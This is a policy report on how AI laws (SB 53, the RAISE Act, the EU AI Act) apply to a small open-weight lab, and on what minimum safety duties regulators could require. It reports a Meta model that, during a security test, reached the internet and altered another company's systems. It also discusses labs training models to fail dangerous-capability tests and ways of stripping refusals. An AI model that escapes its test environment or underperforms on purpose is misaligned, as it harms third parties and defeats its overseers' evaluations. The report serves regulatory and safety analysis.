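California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The invented lab would have to use about 90 times as much training compute before any of these duties applied to it.

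New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same compute level. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with over $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to pay for an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. These requirements would not apply to a lab with twenty staff and little revenue, because it is neither large nor at the frontier.

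Under SB 53, a lab that fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model isn't a frontier developer unless the lab itself uses enough compute to meet the law's threshold for frontier models.

### The White House accord and the federal review

The federal government relies on voluntary commitments, and the invented lab has made none. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX as the six that have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia have published open-weight models, so the accord could in time improve the models that small labs build on.

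The administration also runs a voluntary safety review, about which little is public. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the review apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. The campaign was aimed at possible restrictions on Chinese open models, and MacCarthy thinks it went too far.

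MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy argues that this is no reason to test it less thoroughly. The argument is strong for Meta, whose models are far more capable than the invented lab's. For a mid-capability model, the exclusion probably does little harm, since a government reviewer would have better uses for the time.

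The US government can restrict a particular model without relying on a compute threshold. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both off worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A lab that had already published its weights could not have withdrawn access to them.

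### China and the United Kingdom

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found in mid-2025 that the measures deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and pay less attention to testing for unexpected behaviour. They govern services offered to the public in mainland China, so if a foreign lab only publishes weights, the duties would fall mostly on whichever Chinese company builds a service on them. DeepSeek has voluntarily adopted a release policy that goes further than the measures.

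The United Kingdom has no law aimed at open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues expected an AI bill in 2025. In December 2026, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted international principles first. The UK AI Security Institute tests models and publishes advice, but the invented lab has no legal duty to follow that advice.

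### The rules applied to both kinds of lab

The fine-tuning lab in this table trains the invented lab's model further on a billion tokens of legal text, which takes about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations. Both labs release text models under Apache 2.0 and offer them in every country listed.

| Rule | The invented lab, which pretrains | A lab that fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Copyright policy, training summary and cooperation | None, at about 0.05% of the level for modifications |
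| EU duties for systemic risk | None | None |
| EU ban on systems that make abuse imagery | Not affected, because the model produces only text | Not affected, for the same reason |
| California SB 53 | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act | None | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | None |
| White House accord and federal review | Voluntary, and the lab isn't part of either | The same |
| China's Interim Measures | Duties only if it offers a public service there | The same |
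| United Kingdom | No AI-specific duties | The same |

Either lab takes on more duties if it also runs a product. Under the AI Act, the provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video has to mark the output as artificial in a form that machines can detect. A lab that puts a chat window on its website would face this duty, even though its downloadable weights may not trigger it.

### Laws that apply at any size

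Laws not written for AI can matter more to a small lab than AI laws do. In the United States, it is a federal crime to possess computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of real child abuse. British law treats realistic fakes much like photographs. A lab could break such laws by accident if its training data contains abuse images, or by deliberately testing whether its model can make them. The EU's new ban allows legitimate testing where national law provides a defence, but a lab should take legal advice before running such a test anywhere.

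EU data protection law also applies to developers of any size, and six trillion tokens of web text will contain a lot of personal information. From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from defective software without proving that its maker was careless. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption may cover a charity's model but may not cover one that a startup gives away to attract paying customers.

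A lab that builds on someone else's model is also bound by that model's licence. For instance, if the original developer prohibited military use, the lab can't simply publish its fine-tuned version under Apache 2.0.

### What compliance costs

The best-known official cost estimates are for different duties, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the European Commission estimated that meeting these requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. These estimates now look too low. According to the 2026 amendments, late standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made the burden of the high-risk rules "heavier than expected".

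The invented lab's two remaining EU duties should cost much less than its safety work. At a guess, the training summary might take five working days, because the lab already catalogued its data to filter it, and the copyright policy might take another five, plus $3,000 for a lawyer. The lab can respect opt-outs mainly through software when it collects text, though it loses any useful text it has to leave out. If the lab lost the open-source exemption, it could reuse much of its model card for the extra documents, and a lab outside the EU would also have to pay a representative there.

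Working out which rules apply may be the largest legal burden on a small lab. A big company has lawyers who can compare the EU's guidelines with three state laws, but a lab of twenty people has to take someone off other work to do it, even if nearly all the rules turn out not to apply.

### What no rule reaches

None of these AI laws requires the invented lab to test its model for dangerous biology or hacking skills, or to find out what the model can do without its refusals. Nor do they require the lab to filter its training data for safety or publish a model card. The EU's rules for general-purpose models require incident reporting only for models with systemic risk, so they don't oblige the lab to tell any authority if someone reports a serious fault after release. The training summary has to describe the data the model learned from, but a lab could meet that requirement without checking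 the data for dangerous material.

The laws also don't cover most of what people do to a model after its release. Someone who removes its refusals and publishes the result uses far too little compute to become a provider in the EU, and publishing such a version is generally lawful in itself. The new ban does apply to businesses and other organisations that use a system to make abuse imagery, but the AI Act excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Only ordinary criminal law applies to them, as it does to people who use a model to commit other crimes.

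The small biology model described earlier is the clearest example of a gap in these laws. Its training took 6 × 10²¹ operations, about a seventeenth of the EU's lowest compute threshold, and it produces genetic sequences instead of language. It therefore isn't a general-purpose model, and the Commission can designate only general-purpose models as having systemic risk. The American state laws don't apply to it either. Even if it were the most capable downloadable model of its kind, its developer would owe regulators less paperwork than the developer of a mediocre chatbot.

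## What minimum package regulators could require

A regulator could close some of the gaps in existing law by requiring the practices described so far, but a practice that works when labs choose it may not work as well when the law demands it. A lab that tests its model only to comply with a statute, rather than to find out what the model can do, will look for the cheapest test that counts.

### Five tests for a legal duty

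A practice is a good candidate for a legal duty if it passes five tests:

1. A small lab can afford it.
2. An outsider can check whether the lab did it.
3. It keeps some value once strangers hold the weights.
4. It plausibly lowers harm.
5. A lab can't satisfy it with paperwork alone.

A requirement can be easy to check but accomplish nothing. For example, an inspector can confirm in a minute that a lab has published a safety policy, but the policy may not commit the lab to anything.

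A lab must also be able to do what the law requires. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that duties should match what each party knows and controls. Slater's example is a 2025 California law that requires operating system providers to collect users' ages at account setup. That suits Apple or Microsoft, but volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, some of which have no central accounts. Legislators later exempted anyone who distributes software under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. A duty to monitor users would be the equivalent mistake for open weights, so none of the candidates below includes one.

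| Candidate duty | Affordable? | Checkable by an outsider? | Lasting value? | Lowers harm? | Hard to fake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with reference models, refusals removed | Yes, about $19,000 | Yes, anyone can rerun it | Yes, as evidence | Yes, if a bad result has consequences | Yes, if the regulator fixes the tests |
| Model card with fixed fields | Yes, ten days' work | Mostly | Yes, for the official file | A little | Only if the fields require numbers |
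| Screening of training data | Only for labs that pretrain | Hardly, if the data is private | More than other safeguards | Probably, in biology | No |
| Incident contact | Yes, about 27 days in the first year | Yes, by writing to it | Yes | A little | Mostly |
| Waiting period | Yes, apart from the delay | Yes | Only if somebody uses the time | Not for a mid-capability model | No, a lab can wait and do nothing |
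| Proof of tamper resistance | Not without damaging the model | No, for lack of an agreed test | Little | Little | No |
| Outside audit | Yes for one domain, doubtful for everything | Yes | Yes, as evidence | Mainly near the top of the range | Partly, since the lab picks the auditor |

### What passes and what doesn't

The comparison does best because publishing the weights makes it unusually easy to check. Anyone can download the model, remove its refusals and repeat the tests. For the hypothetical lab's model, that would cost about $5,200: $500 to make a copy without refusals, $4,200 for the hacking tasks and up to $500 for the knowledge questions. A regulator can't do this with a closed model unless the company cooperates.

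A lab would gain from a low score here, whereas developers usually cheat on benchmarks to raise their scores. It could damage the copy when removing the refusals, or train the model to fail the published questions. Random checks would discourage this. If skipping or faking the comparison saves a lab $19,000 and the regulator rechecks one release in ten, the fine has to exceed $190,000 for cheating to lose money on average.

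For most small labs, the comparison would only confirm that their model is unremarkable. It would be useful because it would occasionally reveal a surprise, such as a small model with unusual hacking skill. If one release in 50 is such a surprise (a guess), the regulation would cost small labs about $950,000 in cash for each one it finds. That seems reasonable for a model that could help with serious attacks, but the case for the regulation would be weak if surprises were a hundred times rarer.

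Model cards need fixed fields because nobody can prove a vague statement false. If a lab has to state how many hacking tasks the copy solved, and with what token limit, a regulator can penalize it for a false answer, but not for writing "We take safety seriously." The incident contact helps only after release, and an inspector can test it by sending a message. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked the American government to include a misuse-reporting mechanism in its guidance.

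Data screening has the strongest case for inclusion, because its effects survive fine-tuning on harmless data and it can cost under 1% of a training run. But a lab could check its data against a list of ten words and truthfully report that it had screened it. A regulator would have to specify the word list, the classifier and the threshold, and nobody yet knows which settings work for hacking or in forty languages. For now, it makes more sense to require labs to disclose what they screened for and how much they removed, even if they did no screening.

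A regulator could require developers of image generators to check their training data for known child abuse images. This narrow duty already looks practical because child-protection organisations keep lists of these images' digital fingerprints.

### Why a duty to prove tamper resistance would fail

No small lab could prove tamper resistance today, though it would be an attractive requirement. In TamperBench, even the best defence, TAR, failed against the most damaging attack. TAR also badly reduced the model's general ability.

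A lab could still obtain a certificate if it chose the attacks itself. Random sampling doesn't solve this, because real attackers learn from each failure rather than choosing at random. If 300 randomly chosen attacks all fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate, but only for attacks chosen the same way.

A strict regulator would therefore ban open weights in practice, while a lenient one would certify safeguards that don't last. Lenient certification might be worse than no rule, because a hospital could rely on the certificate and skip its own checks after fine-tuning. Both approaches would also reward labs for accepting damage to their models.

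The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) lists tamper-resistant training as one option among many, and warns that safeguards are often brittle and methods for evaluating them are still immature. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI, made a related complaint about the first draft, asking for more research on safety protocols because developers can't apply ones that don't exist yet.

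The duty would be worth reconsidering if independent attackers with a realistic budget, say $10,000, repeatedly failed to recover a dangerous ability from a model that had kept its scores on general benchmarks. Anthropic points to work with AE Studio on modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. Until a method passes such a test, regulators can require labs to report what happened when they removed the model's refusals, which they need to do for the comparison anyway.

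### The package and its price

The table supports three duties for every organisation that pretrains a model and publishes its weights:

- Before release, compare a copy that doesn't refuse with the strongest open-weight models in biology, chemistry and hacking.
- Publish a model card with fixed fields that apply to the exact file released, including the results of the comparison.
- Keep a working contact for reports, and pass serious ones to a public body.

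The comparison leaves out manipulation and loss of control because neither has a cheap test that an outsider could repeat and trust. A lab that fine-tunes someone else's model for ordinary work would need to provide only a contact and a short card that links to the original results. If it trained the model on material from one of the three domains, it would have to repeat the comparison in that domain.

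| Duty | What the invented lab does | Staff days | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Makes the copy, asks 3,000 questions and runs 40 hacking tasks on the copy and two reference models, with ten tasks on the original as a check | 30 | $15,550 |
| Repeats | Reruns whatever a late change invalidates | 5 | $3,500 |
| Model card | Fills in the fields and updates them for a year | 10 | None |
| Signature | Signs the released files | 1 | None |
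| Incident contact | Answers reports for a year | 27 | None |
| Total | | 73 | $19,050 |

The minimum package would cost the invented lab about 1% of its pretraining bill in cash. The 73 days of staff time would cost more, $36,500 at an assumed $500 a day, bringing the total to about $55,600, or 3% of the bill. The lab would spend no extra cash, because its voluntary plan already includes the whole package, along with practices the law wouldn't require, such as refusal training, the data filter and the biology specialist.

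### The trigger for heavier duties

Heavier duties should apply in any domain where the model matches the strongest open-weight model. Test scores are noisy, so the law has to say how far below the reference model a lab's model must score before it counts as weaker. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the lab's copy solves, *q* the share that the reference model solves and *n* the number of tasks. The heavier duties apply unless:

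*q* − *p* > 1.645 × √[(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) ÷ *n*]

If the two sets of results are independent, a model no better than its rival would exceed the margin on the right-hand side by luck about 5% of the time.

| Lab's copy | Reference model | Gap | Margin needed | Heavier duties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 40 tasks | 24 of 40 | 37.5 points | 16.7 points | No |
| 18 of 40 tasks | 24 of 40 | 15 points | 18.2 points | Yes |
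| 45 of 100 tasks | 60 of 100 | 15 points | 11.5 points | No |

A lab in the middle row can pay to test its model on more tasks to show that it is weaker than the reference. This puts the burden of proof on the lab, but also gives it a way to leave that row that doesn't depend on an official's opinion. The lab must report every run, however, because a model exactly as capable as the reference has a 5% chance of passing once but a 23% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts.

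A model that meets the trigger would first need an outside evaluation in that domain, including tests of a copy trained to be as good as possible at the dangerous task. The lab would then have to explain in writing why it thinks release is acceptable. If the evaluator finds that the model is ahead of existing ones, or can't tell, the lab would offer it only through a restricted service for 90 days so that defenders can prepare. A waiting period makes sense because attackers may not already have an equivalent model.

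For the hypothetical lab, ten days of a specialist's time would cost $15,000, the extra training $5,000, and two chips for 90 days $10,800. The total of $30,800 is about what the lab has left in its safety budget.

A rule that applies only after training can't make a lab filter its training data. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers forecast a model's abilities before training by looking at similar models already in use. A lab that expects to lead in biology should therefore plan to filter its training data, and if it doesn't, an evaluator could ask why.

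### Published proposals

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could stay fully open. Models above certain thresholds would go only to vetted researchers or into sandboxes, and some might never be safe to open. They want government safety institutes to set the thresholds and document the tests, because formal international standards take too long.

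The package above resembles their tiers but defines the boundary by comparison with existing models. A small lab can therefore tell now which side of the boundary its model falls on, but the guarantee is weaker.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidance, a second draft from January 2025, is voluntary and more detailed. It sets seven objectives, from identifying possible misuse before training to disclosing how the developer managed the risk. It covers only marginal risk and allows practices to vary with a developer's size and resources. It recommends starting with cheap tests and running more precise ones only if the results are worrying or unclear. For open-weight models, it suggests offering a hosted service before releasing the weights, keeping a channel for reports of misuse, and working with hosting sites against harmful versions.

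Much of this guidance would suit the invented lab, but it would make a poor statute as written. A developer can meet many of its recommendations by "considering" something, which is reasonable for guidance but doesn't give an inspector a useful test of compliance. It also applies only to models with at least tens of billions of parameters, which leaves out small biology models that the institute acknowledges people can misuse. President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the guidance in the month the draft appeared.

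Ben Brooks, formerly head of public policy at Stability AI, argues in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when there is good evidence of a risk that governments can't reduce more cheaply. He finds exemptions for cheaper models inadequate because they create a "regulatory cliff," where a developer that crosses the threshold faces open-ended liability and has no clear way to comply. Closed developers can cope better because they keep control of their models.

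Brooks's claim that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages is now hard to defend for hacking, given the jumps AISI measured in 2026. The complaint about cliffs is stronger, and is a good reason to apply the trigger one domain at a time and tie it to a fixed list of steps. If necessary, Brooks would also accept outside evaluations, sharing the results with government institutes and a documented release decision for frontier developers. These are close to the heavier duties above, so the disagreement is smaller than the essay's title suggests.

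Small developers have mostly campaigned against bans. In July 2026, the Little Tech Association and nearly 200 startups warned that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would kill hundreds of companies (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). Their main concern is access to models they can build on. Requiring developers to test new models before release wouldn't take away existing ones, though it could reduce the supply of new ones if some developers decided a release wasn't worth the effort.

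On 24 July, 32 companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, published a joint statement against premature restrictions. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that they still acknowledged "real and distinct risks". The statement later had more than 250 signatories.

Anthropic, which sells closed models, wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and opposes a ban on open weights. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*, the proposed thresholds are more than 10²⁵ operations and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The invented lab is far below all three.

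### Do fixed costs favour large firms?

A safety requirement that costs every lab the same amount burdens the smallest labs most. Critics of stricter scrutiny, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, call it potential regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). They fear that safety rules would protect the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. This worry is reasonable because closed labs would benefit from such rules, whatever their motives.

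Testing costs aren't entirely fixed, though, because small models are cheaper to run. For the $5,000 Puro-2B, asking 3,000 questions three times each would cost less than $2 at the chip speeds used earlier, and running ten of the hacking tasks would cost about $70. If a model does very badly on both, the law could let its developer stop testing there. This works only if someone else has already tested the reference models, because running them would cost the developer far more than running Puro-2B.

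Staff time is harder to reduce. A lab of three people can't easily spend 73 days on compliance, so the regulator should provide a form, a script that runs the tests and an example of a completed card. A shared template would also help because, as Slater describes, small projects seldom have the legal expertise to take part when legislators write the rules. If every jurisdiction asked for different fields, the paperwork could easily cost more than the tests.

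### Foreign and anonymous uploaders

Many developers of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and anyone can upload a model under a false name. A national law will therefore miss some of the releases that matter most. MacCarthy, who wants the government to ban models that fail a safety assessment, argues that the law can still apply to the services people use to get these models, such as Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. MacCarthy also compares the problem to gun control, which reduces harm even though criminals break the law.

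The comparison with guns is weak because one person who keeps a banned model, unlike one who keeps a gun, can copy it for everyone else at almost no cost. MacCarthy is more convincing in arguing that a ban would deter ordinary companies and users, and in accepting that offshore services require international cooperation, particularly with China. Anthropic also thinks testing has to be global to be effective.

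The three basic duties depend less on universal compliance than a ban does. A model card and a contact help the customers of each lab that provides them, even if other labs don't. The heavier duties depend more on what other labs do, since a 90-day wait achieves little if a foreign lab publishes an equally strong model in the second week. In that case the regulator should end the wait early, because the comparison that justified it is out of date.

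### Ageing thresholds and rising risk

Developers keep getting the same ability from less compute, so a fixed compute threshold gradually misses more of the models it was meant to cover. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then after two years a lab could match a model at the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations with about 1.1 × 10²⁴, the amount the invented lab used.

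A comparison with current models doesn't go out of date in this way, because the reference model changes whenever someone releases a stronger one. The tests, however, can become too easy. Once every good model solves nearly all 40 hacking tasks, the scores can't show a clear gap between models, so every new model meets the trigger. The regulator would have to replace the easiest tasks perhaps once a year and retest the reference models each time.

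The more serious objection, raised earlier, is that purely relative rules permit more danger as the reference model becomes more dangerous. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel make this objection to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. OpenAI compared the model with a "moving target", used its own framework and had no external oversight.

A regulator therefore needs a fixed ceiling as well as a comparison. It could specify a task, such as guiding novices through most of the steps towards a known biological weapon, and prohibit the release of any model that can perform it, even one below the trigger.

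The drawback of a fixed ceiling is that, once a foreign model has crossed it, stopping a domestic lab from publishing a slightly weaker one may prevent very little harm, by the marginal-risk argument. It would still prevent cheaper, smaller or better-translated versions from spreading. Where to put the ceiling is a political decision as well as a technical one. TechFreedom (2024) noted that an American government review in July 2024 found too little evidence to conclude that restrictions on open weights were warranted. Mandatory comparisons would at least produce better evidence for the next review.

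### Publicly funded testing

Governments could make the package much cheaper by testing the reference models themselves. The invented lab spends $8,800 in cash running hacking tasks on other developers' models for comparison. If 100 labs each did this, they would spend $880,000 to produce the same numbers. A public body could run the tests once for $8,800 in computing costs and publish the scores and settings, which would reduce each lab's bill to about $10,000.

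The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, already does similar work in the United States. It evaluated DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April 2026 and has since assessed GLM-5.2. The White House's voluntary review wouldn't fill this role because it covers only closed models with leading hacking skills (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*).

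A government body could also keep some of the questions secret. If a model does much worse on the published questions than on equally difficult secret ones, its developer may have trained it to fail the published ones. The body can run the secret questions without the lab's help once the weights are public, but by then it can only punish a false result and warn people.

Government testing of every model before release would be a stronger requirement, but a small lab might wait months for its turn. Public money would do more good if spent on reference scores, random checks and full evaluations of models that meet the trigger conditions.

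### Protection for labs that comply

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal liability if they meet certain conditions. For example, courts could presume that a lab took reasonable care if it reported its comparison honestly and answered its incident reports. Somebody harmed by a modified version of the model would then have to show that the lab was careless in some other way.

This would address Brooks's complaint about uncertain liability and give labs a reason to comply even where inspections are rare. However, labs might do no more than the minimum, and a lab that knew of a serious fault could use its completed form to avoid liability. The protection should therefore lapse if the lab reports false results or ignores credible warnings, and it shouldn't cover a release for which the lab skipped the heavier duties.

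Outside researchers need legal protection too, because labs are more likely to report results honestly when others can rerun their tests. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or restrict their accounts. Nobody needs an account to test an open-weight model, so the promise not to sue matters more. A law could go further and make clear that removing a model's refusals in order to test it is legitimate research.

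### Duties on hosting sites

Hosting sites can reach uploaders that a regulator can't. A law could require a site to show whether each popular model has a completed model card and comparison, and to act on well-documented complaints about harmful versions. These rules would cover anyone who uploads to the site, including a Chinese company or an anonymous hobbyist.

Checking every model would be impossible, since Hugging Face had nearly 1.9 million in 2025. Checking the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models, at two hours each, would take 1,000 hours and cost $30,000 at $30 an hour. But a new model would go unchecked until it became popular, and by then many people would have copies. Very heavy penalties might also make a hosting site remove anything doubtful, including versions without refusals that safety researchers need. The site's duty should therefore cover missing information and specific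 complaints rather than the behaviour of every file.

### Paying for safety instead

Governments can also pay labs to do more. Hedlin proposes an advance market commitment, in which the American government promises to pay developers only after they deliver open-weight models that meet set criteria for performance and safety. Hedlin suggests committing tens of billions of dollars for leading models, so the invented lab would receive nothing.

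A rule for government purchases would suit small labs better. Hedlin wants some agencies to prefer secure American open-weight models, and an agency could require the comparison and the card from any lab it buys from. A lab that doesn't want government customers could ignore the requirement, so the rule could supplement the legal duties but not replace them.
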